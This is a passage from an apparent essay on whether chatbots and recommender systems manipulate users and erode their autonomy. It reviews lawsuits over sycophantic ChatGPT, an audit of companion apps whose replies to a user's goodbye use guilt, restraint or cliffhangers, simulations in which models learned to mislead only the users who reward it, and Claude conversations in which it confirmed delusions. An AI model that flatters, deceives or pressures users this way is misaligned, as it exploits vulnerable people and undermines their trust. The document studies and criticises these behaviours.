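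*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes further complaints, filed in October 2026 by eight state attorneys general, who mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety. They also cite sycophancy and imitated emotion as evidence that OpenAI works to manipulate users and make them dependent. This allegation of intent goes well beyond the carelessness that OpenAI has admitted.

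Private plaintiffs filed four suits on the same day as the states. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, describes one on behalf of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died by suicide. The suit alleges that he had no history of mental health problems and that ChatGPT led him, over three months of philosophical conversation, to see life as suffering. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of manipulation by ChatGPT left them with psychosis. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man who already had bipolar disorder and alleges that ChatGPT drove him deeper into delusions he had shared with it.

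The coordinated proceeding is still at an early stage. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Tech Justice Law expects its October cases to join. One open question is whether ChatGPT is a product, since OpenAI calls it a "software-based service" and product liability law may not cover services. In a similar case against the company behind Character.AI, a federal court in Florida treated the chatbot as a product because the claims were about specific design features.

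These suits are weak evidence about the April update. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* traces the coordinated cases to GPT-4o in general, which people used for many months, whereas the update lasted less than a week. Lawyers also select the worst passages from long conversations. As in Kaley's case against Meta and YouTube, it is hard to separate the software's effects from problems the person already had.

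These cases should be easier to judge than hers in one respect, though, because a chat log preserves exactly what the system wrote to the person, whereas nobody can fully reconstruct years of a child's feed. The logs won't show why the model replied as it did, but OpenAI's internal records of its reward signals might, if the plaintiffs obtain them.

### What a sycophancy score can show about newer models

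Cheng and colleagues tested the 11 models between March and August 2025, and companies have released several generations since. So the 51% figure may not describe the chatbots people use at the end of 2026.

Williams and colleagues found that sycophancy scores can miss the most worrying behaviour. They gave their manipulative models two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. Training on user approval often had little effect on the scores, and the model that had learned to target 2% of users scored the same as the original. Adding safety examples to the training improved the scores but did not much reduce harmful replies in the therapy setting.

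Standard tests ask a model the same questions but give it little information about the user. Repeating each question while varying the user's apparent history from independent to dependent would be more likely to reveal a model that flatters only the people most likely to reward it.

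## Companion chatbots that discourage users from leaving

Companion apps such as Replika, Chai and Character.AI sell an ongoing emotional relationship with a chatbot that acts as a friend, a partner or a fictional character. Most people use ChatGPT, by contrast, to get answers. Some companion chatbots plead with users who say goodbye, and experiments suggest that this keeps users talking longer.

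### Users and revenue

A Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries found that 33% had used AI as a companion (Gault, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, 2026). The figure may include people who confide in ChatGPT, since the question was about how they used AI. In most countries, those with AI companions were more likely to rate the relationship as medium than as high or low in quality. According to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’* (2026), 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social involvement with such bots. Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025) cites an earlier finding that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion.

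Companion chatbot apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising. Character.AI's accounts became public when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) summarises its chief executive's sworn declaration. The app had about 12 million monthly users, who averaged about 120 minutes a day on it. In August 2026 it took in $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from advertising, a total of about 44 cents per user, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

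A longer chatbot conversation is profitable only if it brings in enough extra advertising, or keeps enough people subscribed, to cover the added computing. A feed mostly replays existing videos, but a chatbot has to compute every reply, and computing made up 45% of Character.AI's costs. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, argue that companies still have a strong motive to hold on to users, because people spend long sessions on companion apps but many eventually abandon them.

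### What the apps reply to a goodbye

People usually close an app without saying anything, but some chatbot users say goodbye first. De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 23% of 2,650 conversations with Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, and in 11.5% of 20,810 conversations with Flourish, a companion app for well-being. Farewells were more common in longer conversations. A farewell allows the software to detect that the user is about to leave and to reply before they do.

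To find out how the apps respond to this signal, the researchers audited six popular ones and collected 200 replies from each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, and the researchers then sent a scripted goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now". Only the apps' replies were real, although the paper refers to "real farewells". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, and they agreed almost every time.

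They counted 59% of PolyBuzz's replies as manipulative, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.AI's and 13.5% of Chai's, an average of 37.4%. Flourish, which belongs to a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app can let people go. The profit motive may not explain the other apps' behaviour, though, because Flourish also differs from most of them in offering a single wellness companion instead of many characters.

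The table shows the six tactics, with messages that the researchers took from the audit and later tested in an experiment. The shares add up to more than 100% because a reply could use more than one tactic.

| Tactic | Message in the experiment | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already? We were just starting to get to know each other!" | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
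| Guilt, or "emotional neglect" | "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "You're just going to leave? I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint | "Grabs you by the arm before you can leave", then "No, you're not going." | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
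| Ignoring the goodbye | Not tested | 3% | – | – |
| None (neutral farewell) | "Goodbye and take care. I hope you have a calm and peaceful day" | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |

A chatbot may ignore a user's goodbye and continue the conversation. For example, if Jonas wrote that he was going to bed, it might ask which film he had liked best.

The researchers' standard for manipulation was fairly low. The most common tactic was a remark like "You're leaving already?", which a human friend might well say kindly. Guilt and restraint, the hardest tactics to defend, were less common, but they appeared after only four exchanges with a new user.

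### How long people stayed, and why

In the main experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion the researchers built on GPT-4. The researchers then told them in a message that their required time was over and had them send a farewell. Jessie answered with one of the replies in the table, chosen at random, and participants could either leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid for the extra time but did not tell participants this in advance.

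All five tactics kept people chatting longer and made them write more than the neutral farewell did. The paper's headline claim that manipulation increased engagement "by up to 14×" comes from the number of messages people sent after the fear-of-missing-out line. The multiple is so large partly because people who got a neutral farewell wrote almost nothing. In absolute terms, the most effective tactic added about three messages and 80 seconds.

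To test what explained the effect, De Freitas and colleagues then asked participants how angry, curious and guilty Jessie's reply had made them feel, and how much they had expected to enjoy continuing. Curiosity explained much of the response to the fear-of-missing-out line, since people wanted to know what the "one more thing" was. Anger helped explain why people wrote more under every tactic, but not why they stayed longer, probably because angry participants objected and then left. Neither guilt nor expected enjoyment explained any of the effects.

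This part of the evidence is weaker than the comparison of times because the researchers assigned the messages at random but not the feelings, which people reported only after the conversation had ended. The result for guilt may also depend on the setting. Few people feel they owe much to a chatbot after talking to it for fifteen minutes, but someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year might.

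A second experiment, with 1,160 people, gives better evidence about enjoyment. It compared the fear-of-missing-out line with the neutral farewell after conversations of 5 or 15 minutes. The line raised curiosity from about 51 to 68 points out of 100, but expected enjoyment stayed at about 57. The line worked as well after 5 minutes as after 15, so its effect does not seem to depend on an established relationship.

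The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants answered one of the five manipulative replies. About three-quarters of these participants repeated that they were leaving. Some 43% were polite, including many who had received the message in which Jessie described grabbing their arm, and 15% reacted badly. One person answered the guilt message with "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

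The participants said goodbye because a message told them to, whereas real users choose to leave and may need to be somewhere, so the study could overstate how well the tactics work. It could also understate their effect, because real users may be lonely or in love with the companion, while the participants were paid strangers to it. De Freitas and colleagues did not follow anyone over time, so their study doesn't show whether staying an extra minute at each goodbye becomes a habit or starts to irritate users.

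### Pressure in plain view

A companion chatbot's plea to stay appears on the screen in plain words at the moment it is meant to work, unlike the steering in the e-book experiments or the ranking of a feed. If manipulation must be covert, as Susser and colleagues hold, many of these pleas are hard to count as manipulation.

Accounts that treat manipulation as pressure fit these chatbots better. Jessie's "I need you" works much like the doctor's hint that a patient's refusal would be upsetting. Recognising the pressure doesn't remove it, because ignoring someone who has just spoken feels rude, even when the speaker is software. Anger doesn't protect people much either, since a user who writes back to complain is still in the conversation.

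Some of these messages are also deceptive. "I exist solely for you" is false if the same model is talking to millions of other people, and "one more thing" is misleading if the chatbot has nothing to add. A defender could reply that users know they are taking part in a fiction, and that some of them want a clingy or possessive character. That defence is reasonable if the user chose the character for this quality, but poor if the app answers new users this way by default.

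A last experiment suggests that the most effective tactic, appealing to the fear of missing out, does little to drive users away. De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one goodbye and one reply from an invented app, then asked how likely they were to stop using it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 46 after a neutral reply, 74 after the restraint message and 70 after the guilt message. After the fear-of-missing-out message it was 43, not significantly different from the neutral reply, even though people rated that message as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye.

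A company that tested several farewells and kept the one with the best figures would therefore probably end up with the cliffhanger, even if nobody there had decided to exploit people's curiosity. This is how Carroll and colleagues expect unintended manipulation to arise. But De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the real apps' replies came from. Developers may have written instructions to keep users talking, or training may have rewarded long conversations. A language model may also just be imitating parting scenes in romantic fiction. On Character.AI, where users write most of the characters, a user may have written a boyfriend character to be jealous. Finding out which explanation is right would require the companies' instructions and training records.

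### Character.AI and Replika

Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded Character.AI in 2021. (Daniel De Freitas is not Julian De Freitas, the Harvard researcher who led the farewell study.) In October 2024 Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, sued the company, its founders and Google. She alleged that long, intimate conversations with the app's chatbots led her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, to take his own life (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

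The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that they also settled four other cases. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. No jury heard the evidence, so no court has found that the chatbots caused or contributed to her son's death. The settlement is weak evidence of whether they did, because a company may pay to avoid a trial it would have won.

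*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes a newly unredacted complaint in which Kentucky's attorney general further alleges that Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to starve or injure themselves in conversations from 2025, some of them with children. Character.AI has since added safety measures, and Oberoi could not reproduce the behaviour. The company began restricting open-ended chats for under-18s in October 2025 and eventually ended them.

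Two days after the bankruptcy filing, a large group of states told the court that any sale had to address child safety and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) quotes their claim that the company had marketed the app as harmless "despite knowing that its chatbots posed serious safety risks". The states' notice reserves their right to object later, so it contains accusations and no findings. Oregon Department of Justice's *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (2026) adds that some characters presented themselves as therapists or doctors, and that the company holds users' private conversations about sensitive matters.

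Character.ai announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition had won the auction for its platform with a bid of over $32 million. Adults' chat histories will move with their accounts, but under-18s' accounts and data will not. The court is due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December. The company presents the transfer as a way for users to keep their characters, which many will want. But what someone has confided to a companion is also an unusually good guide to that person's weak points.

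Regulators' findings against Replika concern data protection, not manipulation. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka, the company behind the app, to stop processing Italian users' data, citing risks to children and emotionally vulnerable people. In 2025 it fined Luka €5 million for processing the data without a valid legal basis and failing to check users' ages. In the United States, advocacy groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, in January 2025. They alleged that Replika's advertising was deceptive and that its design encouraged emotional dependence. That September the FTC ordered seven companies, including the one behind Character.AI, to explain how they test and make money from companion chatbots, as part of an inquiry that did not accuse them of wrongdoing.

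### Relief from loneliness and signs of dependence

Julian De Freitas, who led the farewell study, has also produced some of the best evidence in favour of these products. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), he and his colleagues found that a short conversation with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person, and more than watching YouTube videos. People who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week were less lonely after the conversations throughout that week. Feeling heard seemed to explain much of the benefit.

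Longer studies are less encouraging. In a 2025 study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues had 981 people use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. Those who used it most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more. In Gallup's survey, young people who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, but Gault quotes the researchers' warning that they could not tell which caused the other.

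Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) avoided much of this difficulty by varying the chatbot. In randomised trials with 3,532 people, they adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with the user more or less strongly. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less and less, but showed growing signs of attachment and became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A month of use brought no detectable benefit to their emotional or social health.

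These results can all be true, because a conversation may relieve loneliness for an evening without making anyone less lonely by the end of the month. Kirk and colleagues found that people wanted more of something they enjoyed less, which resembles the farewell experiments, where curiosity and anger rather than enjoyment kept people chatting. Kirk and colleagues' finding is the stronger reason for concern because it covers a month instead of a minute. Still, most people in these studies were not isolated. For someone with nobody else to talk to, an evening's relief may be worth a lot, and a ban on companion chatbots would take that away.

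### Laws for companion chatbots

New York's first law on companion chatbots took effect in November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation, and every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure. Operators must also disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person might think it is. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material and remind the user every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. An early version of the bill would have required operators to prevent tactics that encourage more use, but legislators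 removed that requirement.

Neither law does much to stop chatbots from discouraging users from leaving when they say goodbye. Telling users that a chatbot is an AI may not help, because the participants in the experiments knew that Jessie was an AI and many were polite to it anyway. The three-hour reminders will also miss many users, since even Character.AI's users averaged only two hours a day.

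New York went much further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed bill S9051B. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that it prohibits a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature in chatbots' conversations with under-18s from 1 January 2027. These include encouraging self-harm and pretending to be human, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. Brinsa (2026) adds in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* that the bill restricts simulated emotions, flattery and the use of things a child has confided earlier. In a memo, the bill's sponsor objects to chatbots that make young users feel guilty for leaving by simulating sadness, much like the "emotional neglect" tactic in the farewell study. A rule against simulated emotions would not by itself stop the cliffhanger, because "one more thing"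 expresses no emotion.

Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) quotes the law's definition, which is broad enough to include general assistants as well as companion apps, with exemptions for uses such as customer service. Operators must treat every user as a minor until they have checked the user's age, and the attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. Age checks reduce users' privacy. To limit this, the law requires a method that doesn't depend on government identification, and providers must delete the data afterwards.

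California added its own law in September 2026. Levy reports that it requires chatbot developers to assess the risks their models pose to children, show what they did to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit. An audit could examine how a chatbot responds when users say goodbye, as De Freitas and colleagues did using 200 conversations per app.

Both 2026 laws are meant to protect children, but everyone who stayed to answer Jessie was an adult. Once a user has proved she is an adult, New York's S9051B does not stop a companion chatbot from telling her that it exists solely for her.

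## What the cases share and whether they show a loss of autonomy

The table compares the seven cases on the four axes that Carroll and colleagues described, and lists the kind of evidence behind each case. "Laboratory" includes online experiments with paid participants.

| Case | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeds on Facebook and X | Predicted clicks, replies and shares | To increase activity; nobody seems to have wanted anger | Users cannot see how a post is scored | More anger and hostility in feeds; small or no changes in views | Field experiments, internal documents |
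| Endless scrolling | Time in the app and return visits | Designers wanted people to stay | Scrolling is obvious, personalisation much less so | More use than people plan; serious harm to one user, according to a jury | Field experiments, a verdict, regulators' allegations |
| Simulated recommenders | Total clicks over many rounds | None | Not applicable | Altered tastes and opinions in simulated users | Simulation |
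| Targeted persuasion | Votes, sales or changed minds | Humans wanted the effect | Ranges from open debate to false identities | Some false claims; changes of opinion that mostly fade | Field and laboratory |
| Paid recommendations in chatbots | Payment for clicks or sales | Researchers told the models to sell | Most readers noticed nothing | Steered choices, which few readers reversed | Laboratory |
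| Flattering ChatGPT update | Users' approval | None to manipulate, but OpenAI was careless | Users take an echo for an outside opinion | Less willingness to apologise; deaths alleged | Company's account, laboratory, simulation, allegations |
| Companion chatbots | Longer use and subscriptions | Unknown | Pleas to stay are in plain view | A minute or so of extra chat; self-harm alleged | App audit, laboratory, allegations |

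In every row, the user's response either raises a model's score in training or makes money for a company. Users seldom see how this works. Jonas cannot see the weights that put a post at the top of his feed, and he does not know how his rating of a chatbot's reply will change the model. People who read a companion chatbot's plea to stay cannot tell where it came from either.

The cases differ most in whether a human wanted the effect. The Zurich researchers wanted to change minds on Reddit, whereas nobody at OpenAI seems to have wanted ChatGPT to encourage rash decisions. The evidence is best where a human wanted the effect, because researchers could then expose some people to the influence and compare them with others. This is a problem for Carroll and colleagues' argument, since the clearest demonstrations of influence that nobody chose are simulations. The April update is the main exception,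 because it was a real product and OpenAI has explained how the effect arose.

### Endorsing the wants one acts on

The argument's second step is that manipulation undermines autonomy. Whether it does depends on what autonomy requires. Philosophers disagree about this, and two examples show how much their disagreement affects the answer. Jonas limits himself to half an hour of TikTok a night but usually goes over. Mara asks a shopping chatbot for a spy novel. The chatbot, on a seller's instructions, talks her into a sponsored one without telling her it is sponsored, and she is pleased with the book.

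On hierarchical accounts such as Harry Frankfurt's, people are autonomous when they endorse the wants they act on. This endorsement is a second-order preference, meaning a preference about one's own wants. Gerald Dworkin defended a similar view, that autonomy is the capacity to reflect on one's wants and accept or change them. In his early work, he also required that nobody else had tampered with that reflection.

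Jonas fails the hierarchical test because he acts on a desire he would rather not have. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, likens such users to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". But only reluctant users fail this test, so someone who is happy about spending the same two hours on TikTok passes it.

Mara also passes, at least on Frankfurt's version, because she wanted the novel and doesn't mind being someone who reads spy novels. She would probably fail Dworkin's early version, because the chatbot interfered with her reflection by describing the other books as dull.

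Brown argues that recommender systems work against second-order desires by design, because they learn from behaviour. Suppose Jonas stops at a video for twelve seconds. He may have enjoyed it, hated it, or looked up because someone spoke to him, but the software records the same twelve seconds in each case. Brown borrows the point from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that someone watching a smoker light up cannot tell whether he is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack.

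This shows that such a system cannot reliably identify what its users want to want. But a person's clicks and considered wishes often agree, so it doesn't show that the system will usually frustrate those wishes. In Milli and colleagues' audit of Twitter, the two clearly conflicted over political tweets, but users slightly preferred the ranked selection overall.

Brown also thinks feeds can help people become who they want to be. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. The recommendations led her to ask a question, which she answered herself. Brown contrasts her with an invented user, Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. Farah concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and begins to avoid her family, but she was shown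 the posts only because of which part of London she lives in. People can learn about themselves from a recommendation much more safely if they know why they received it.

The main weakness of the hierarchical account is that it can count a thoroughly manipulated person as autonomous. Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, point out that accounts of this kind have trouble with manipulation and addiction, since an addict who is content to be one may count as autonomous. A recommender that changed only Jonas's tastes would leave him with tastes he did not endorse. If it also led him to endorse them, the account would count him as autonomous.

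### How a want arose

John Christman's historical account is meant to deal with this problem. Roughly, a want is a person's own if they would not reject it after reflecting on how it arose, provided nothing distorts the reflection. Jonas's new tastes could fail this test even if a recommender had made him content with them, because he might disown them on learning where they came from.

The historical test adds little in Jonas's case, because he already disowns the urge to keep scrolling and knows roughly how he got it. The test is more relevant to a user who is content to scroll. He might be indignant to learn how carefully a company had tested its notifications on people like him, or he might not mind. On this account, the same app could leave one user's autonomy intact and damage another's, depending on how each would react to learning about the testing.

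Salvi and colleagues' e-book experiment offers some evidence on Mara's case, because it came close to carrying out Christman's test. When readers who had kept their book learned which books were sponsored, only about one in seven changed their mind, on balance. By this measure, most of the steered choices were the readers' own. But Christman's test requires people to know the relevant history, and knowing that a book is sponsored is different from knowing that the chatbot talked down its rivals. Also, few people would care much about how they came to choose a cheap e-book.

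Other people help shape most of what we want. Jonas may like trains because his grandfather did, and nobody thinks he is less autonomous for that. Bonicalzi and colleagues note that accounts which rule out some causal histories struggle to say, without being arbitrary, which ones count against autonomy and which are just the ordinary causes of behaviour. Christman leaves the decision to the person concerned. This avoids imposing a list from outside, but it also means that people who rarely object to how they were influenced will rarely count as manipulated.

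### Subjection to another person's will

Joseph Raz, whom Susser and colleagues quote, wrote that the idea behind autonomy is that "people should make their own lives". He thought this required suitable mental abilities, a decent range of options and independence. Coercion and manipulation take away a person's independence because they subject that person's will to someone else's.

Raz's condition reverses Frankfurt's verdicts. Mara fails it, even though she likes the book, because a seller decided which book she should leave with and used her trust in the chatbot to make that happen. Jonas seems to pass it for infinite scroll and autoplay. TikTok uses these features to keep him watching, but it does so openly. The decision is still his, even if he decides badly, so the problem lies in his own will.

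So either manipulation or loss of autonomy can occur without the other. Jonas has lost some control of his life although no one manipulated him, and Mara was manipulated into a choice she endorses. On Raz's account, manipulation undermines autonomy almost by definition, but on Frankfurt's it does so only when it leaves people acting on desires they reject.

Independence is also hard to apply to the cases that worry Carroll and colleagues most. If nobody wanted ChatGPT to flatter its users, it is unclear whose will the users were subject to. Saying that the software has a will of its own would assume a lot about a system trained to predict text and produce responses people approve of.

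Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* avoids the difficulty by looking at the person influenced instead of the influencer. On his account, behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it in the right way. Othello's jealousy is manipulated because Iago wronged him by causing it, and Klenk argues that this would still be true if Iago were an android. If people who ask a chatbot for an outside opinion are entitled to a candid one, then someone who refuses to apologise because a flattering chatbot took their side has been manipulated, whatever OpenAI intended.

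That result is attractive, but it makes whether the user was manipulated depend on a further disputed question, which is what a chatbot, or the company behind it, owes its users. Klenk also accepts that the injustice may be trivial, as in flirting, so knowing only that an influence was manipulative would tell us little about how bad it was.

### Does the influence have to be hidden?

Susser and colleagues argue that the influence in a case like Mara's is wrong because it is hidden. Everyone is under countless influences, they say, but people don't feel constantly manipulated because they can usually notice an influence, allow for it, and include it when they explain their decisions. Mara would say that she chose the book because it sounded gripping and the others sounded slow. Through no fault of her own, she would leave out the hidden influence, which is the most important part of the explanation.

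To show why even benevolent manipulation does this harm, Susser and colleagues imagine someone whose lifelong bad habit disappears overnight. The person would be delighted, but might also be confused and suspicious about what caused the change.

The argument works well for Mara but poorly for Jonas, who can explain why he is still scrolling at midnight. It also doesn't easily cover open influence. In an article on online manipulation, Klenk objects that manipulation need not be hidden, and he gives several examples. A father who thinks New York is dangerous repeatedly tells his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes, until she feels too guilty to travel. An employee competing for a promotion drinks in front of a rival who is a recovering alcoholic, offers her drinks and makes no secret of why. Zaire, an expert in online marketing, sees more and more advertisements for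 baby products as she approaches 30. Although she knows exactly why she is seeing them, she begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

It is very hard to deny that the alcoholic's case shows a loss of autonomy. Zaire's case is less convincing, because an advertisement may prompt a person to reconsider a decision without manipulating her.

Klenk also objects to the requirement that manipulation be successfully hidden. Under that definition, a car salesman who plays on a customer's vanity stops being a manipulator as soon as the customer sees through him. It seems wrong that his being a manipulator should depend on how alert the customer is. The definition also suggests that victims could have prevented the manipulation by paying attention, and it encourages governments to educate the public instead of restraining companies.

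Susser and colleagues have a partial answer. They write that the attempt to hide an influence is what matters, and that someone who is found out has tried to manipulate and failed. The salesman can be blamed for the attempt, as a pickpocket can for reaching into an empty pocket. But this doesn't cover the rival who drinks openly, since he never tried to hide anything.

Klenk defines a manipulator as someone who disregards whether a method of influence reveals reasons to the other person. Such a person would have used the same method even if it revealed none. This definition covers open influence as well as hidden influence. Klenk first called manipulative influence "careless". In *Rethinking Manipulation*, he explains that he now prefers "indifference" because "carelessness" suggested laziness, whereas many manipulators plan with great care.

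An example from Susser and colleagues shows how the definitions differ. When Uber drivers tried to log off, the app reminded them how close they were to an earnings target. Susser and colleagues are unsure that this manipulated the drivers, because the reminder was open and may have been accurate, and some drivers surely saw what it was for. On Klenk's view, the reminder was manipulative if Uber would have shown a message with no useful information instead, had that kept more drivers on the road. This would be true even though the reminder happened to give drivers a reason to keep working. The same test could be applied to a companion chatbot's "one more thing".

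Klenk seems to be right that manipulation need not be hidden. If indifference is enough, as his definition holds, many more of the seven cases count as manipulation. But his definition also makes it harder to show that manipulation undermines autonomy, because Klenk does not treat manipulation as wrong in itself and suspects that it is often permissible, for instance when parents deal with small children. Susser and colleagues define manipulation more narrowly, as the hidden exploitation of people's weaknesses. Such exploitation plausibly does damage autonomy, but outside experiments few of the cases clearly involve it. An argument that uses the broad definition to find manipulation and the narrow one to condemn it relies on two different senses of the word.

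### Power over many people

The philosophers Claire Benn and Seth Lazar deny that manipulation has to be covert. They accept that targeted advertising and recommender systems sometimes manipulate individuals, but they don't think this is the main problem. They judge the seriousness of manipulation by how likely it was to work and how much worse off it leaves the person. By that standard, most targeted advertising is minor, because it seldom works on any given person and usually affects only which product they buy.

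Benn and Lazar are more concerned about what they call stochastic manipulation, which has a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour but a noticeable effect on a large group. Suppose a platform's ranking changed the vote of one user in 500. A user picked at random would almost certainly have voted the same way without it, but among ten million users, 20,000 would vote differently, which could settle a close election. Benn and Lazar object mainly to a few people having this power over a population, however it is used.

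They add that only the companies can find out how well the influence works, and compare this to a town where something in the water may be affecting people's minds and only one private firm can test it. They also argue that the suspicion of manipulation is corrosive even when exaggerated, because citizens who think their opponents are under remote control will see little point in debating them. If that is right, people who overstate the power of algorithms contribute to the damage.

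Benn and Lazar's argument is a good reason to want oversight of large platforms, and it holds despite the finding that effects on individuals are small. But it concerns how a society governs itself and would hold even if every user remained autonomous, so it doesn't support the claim that individuals are losing their autonomy. It also depends on there being a real effect to multiply across users. If the true figure were zero in 500, the total across ten million users would also be zero, and studies of campaign contact and of covert chatbots have found effects close to zero.

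### What the sceptics get right

The sceptics' best evidence is that the effects are small, which does not fit the idea that these systems control people. Facebook's emotional contagion experiment changed about one word in a thousand that users wrote, personal data added less than half a point to a chatbot's persuasiveness, and eight weeks of covert persuasion barely influenced anyone.

People also resist manipulation. About three-quarters of those who answered one of Jessie's manipulative messages repeated that they were leaving. Voters discounted a chatbot's arguments when they had been told it was biased against their party. Benn and Lazar, who criticize these systems, agree that advertising tends to sway people less when more is at stake.

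Bonicalzi and colleagues argue that people's surroundings shape them much more than they like to think, and that it would be naive to imagine a self insulated from outside influence. Even choices that seem rational and characteristic of a person may owe a lot to cues they didn't notice. If autonomy required freedom from all such influence, nobody would ever have had it, and algorithms could not take it away.

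This last point defeats the argument only if autonomy requires freedom from influence, and none of the three accounts requires that. On the first, autonomy depends on whether people endorse what they want; on the second, on whether they would reject the way they came to want it; and on the third, on whether they have been made to serve someone else's will. A person under many influences can be autonomous by all three standards.

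Small effects also do not show that a company has treated people properly, as the complaints about the emotional contagion experiment illustrated. Bonicalzi and colleagues distinguish between being autonomous and having one's autonomy respected. A website built to mislead its visitors fails to respect their autonomy even if they are too experienced to be fooled.

The findings of small effects are mostly averages, however, and an average can hide a few people who are badly affected. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to mislead the 2% of users who rewarded it for doing so and behaved well with everyone else. Finding out whether this happens to real people requires a very large sample, because the relevant conversations are unusual.

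### Signs of disempowerment in conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values.

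A transcript rarely shows what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to it. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe". For conversations rated moderate or severe, Opus 4.5 also checked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as the user acting on a false belief or expressing regret. The table combines these results with the rates in Anthropic's own summary.

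| What the conversation could distort | Example of a severe case | Severe potential | Signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms that the government is plotting against the user | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only Claude to say what is right or wrong | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | The user hands over many decisions and sends messages as Claude wrote them | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

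These low rates support the sceptics' view of the typical conversation, but the rates are much higher for some subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% for software development. At the same rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

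Agreement was a more common cause than false information. Users said that people were spying on them or that they had a divine calling, Claude answered with words like "CONFIRMED", and the users often developed the idea further. In other conversations, people asked for a complete script for a message to a partner or relative, including the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending it. Some who sent such messages came back and said they regretted it. One summary of their remarks is "It wasn't me", which is close to what philosophers mean by an inauthentic action.

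The study gives some support to the concern about vulnerable users. About one conversation in 300 showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Conversations had disempowering potential more often when the user seemed more vulnerable, attached or dependent, and that potential also seemed to have been realised more often. But this is a correlation, and people in a crisis may arrive with distorted beliefs that they would perhaps have acted on without a chatbot.

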